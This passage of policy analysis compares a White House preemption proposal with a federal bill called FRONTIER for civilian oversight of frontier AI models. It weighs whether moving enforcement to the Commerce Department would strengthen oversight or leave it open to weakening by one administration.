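Federal preemption could either end civilian oversight of frontier AI or move it to Washington, depending on the proposal. The White House's recommendations would nearly end it for model development. FRONTIER would move it to Washington and strengthen it by letting civilian officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, order new assessments after an incident and stop a dangerous model, none of which the three state laws allow. The bill gives no power to the NSA, but it does not repeal Executive Order 14409, so the classified review of frontier models could continue alongside the new civilian system.

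Moving oversight to Washington would also make it depend more on one administration. The Commerce Department, which sent the export control letter to Anthropic, would run FRONTIER, and its secretary answers to the president. State attorneys general could sue companies under the federal law, but the U.S. attorney general could halt a state's suit by filing one over the same violations. A president who wanted weak enforcement could use that power to settle cases cheaply. A federal floor would protect better, because California could still enforce its own law if the Commerce Department did nothing.
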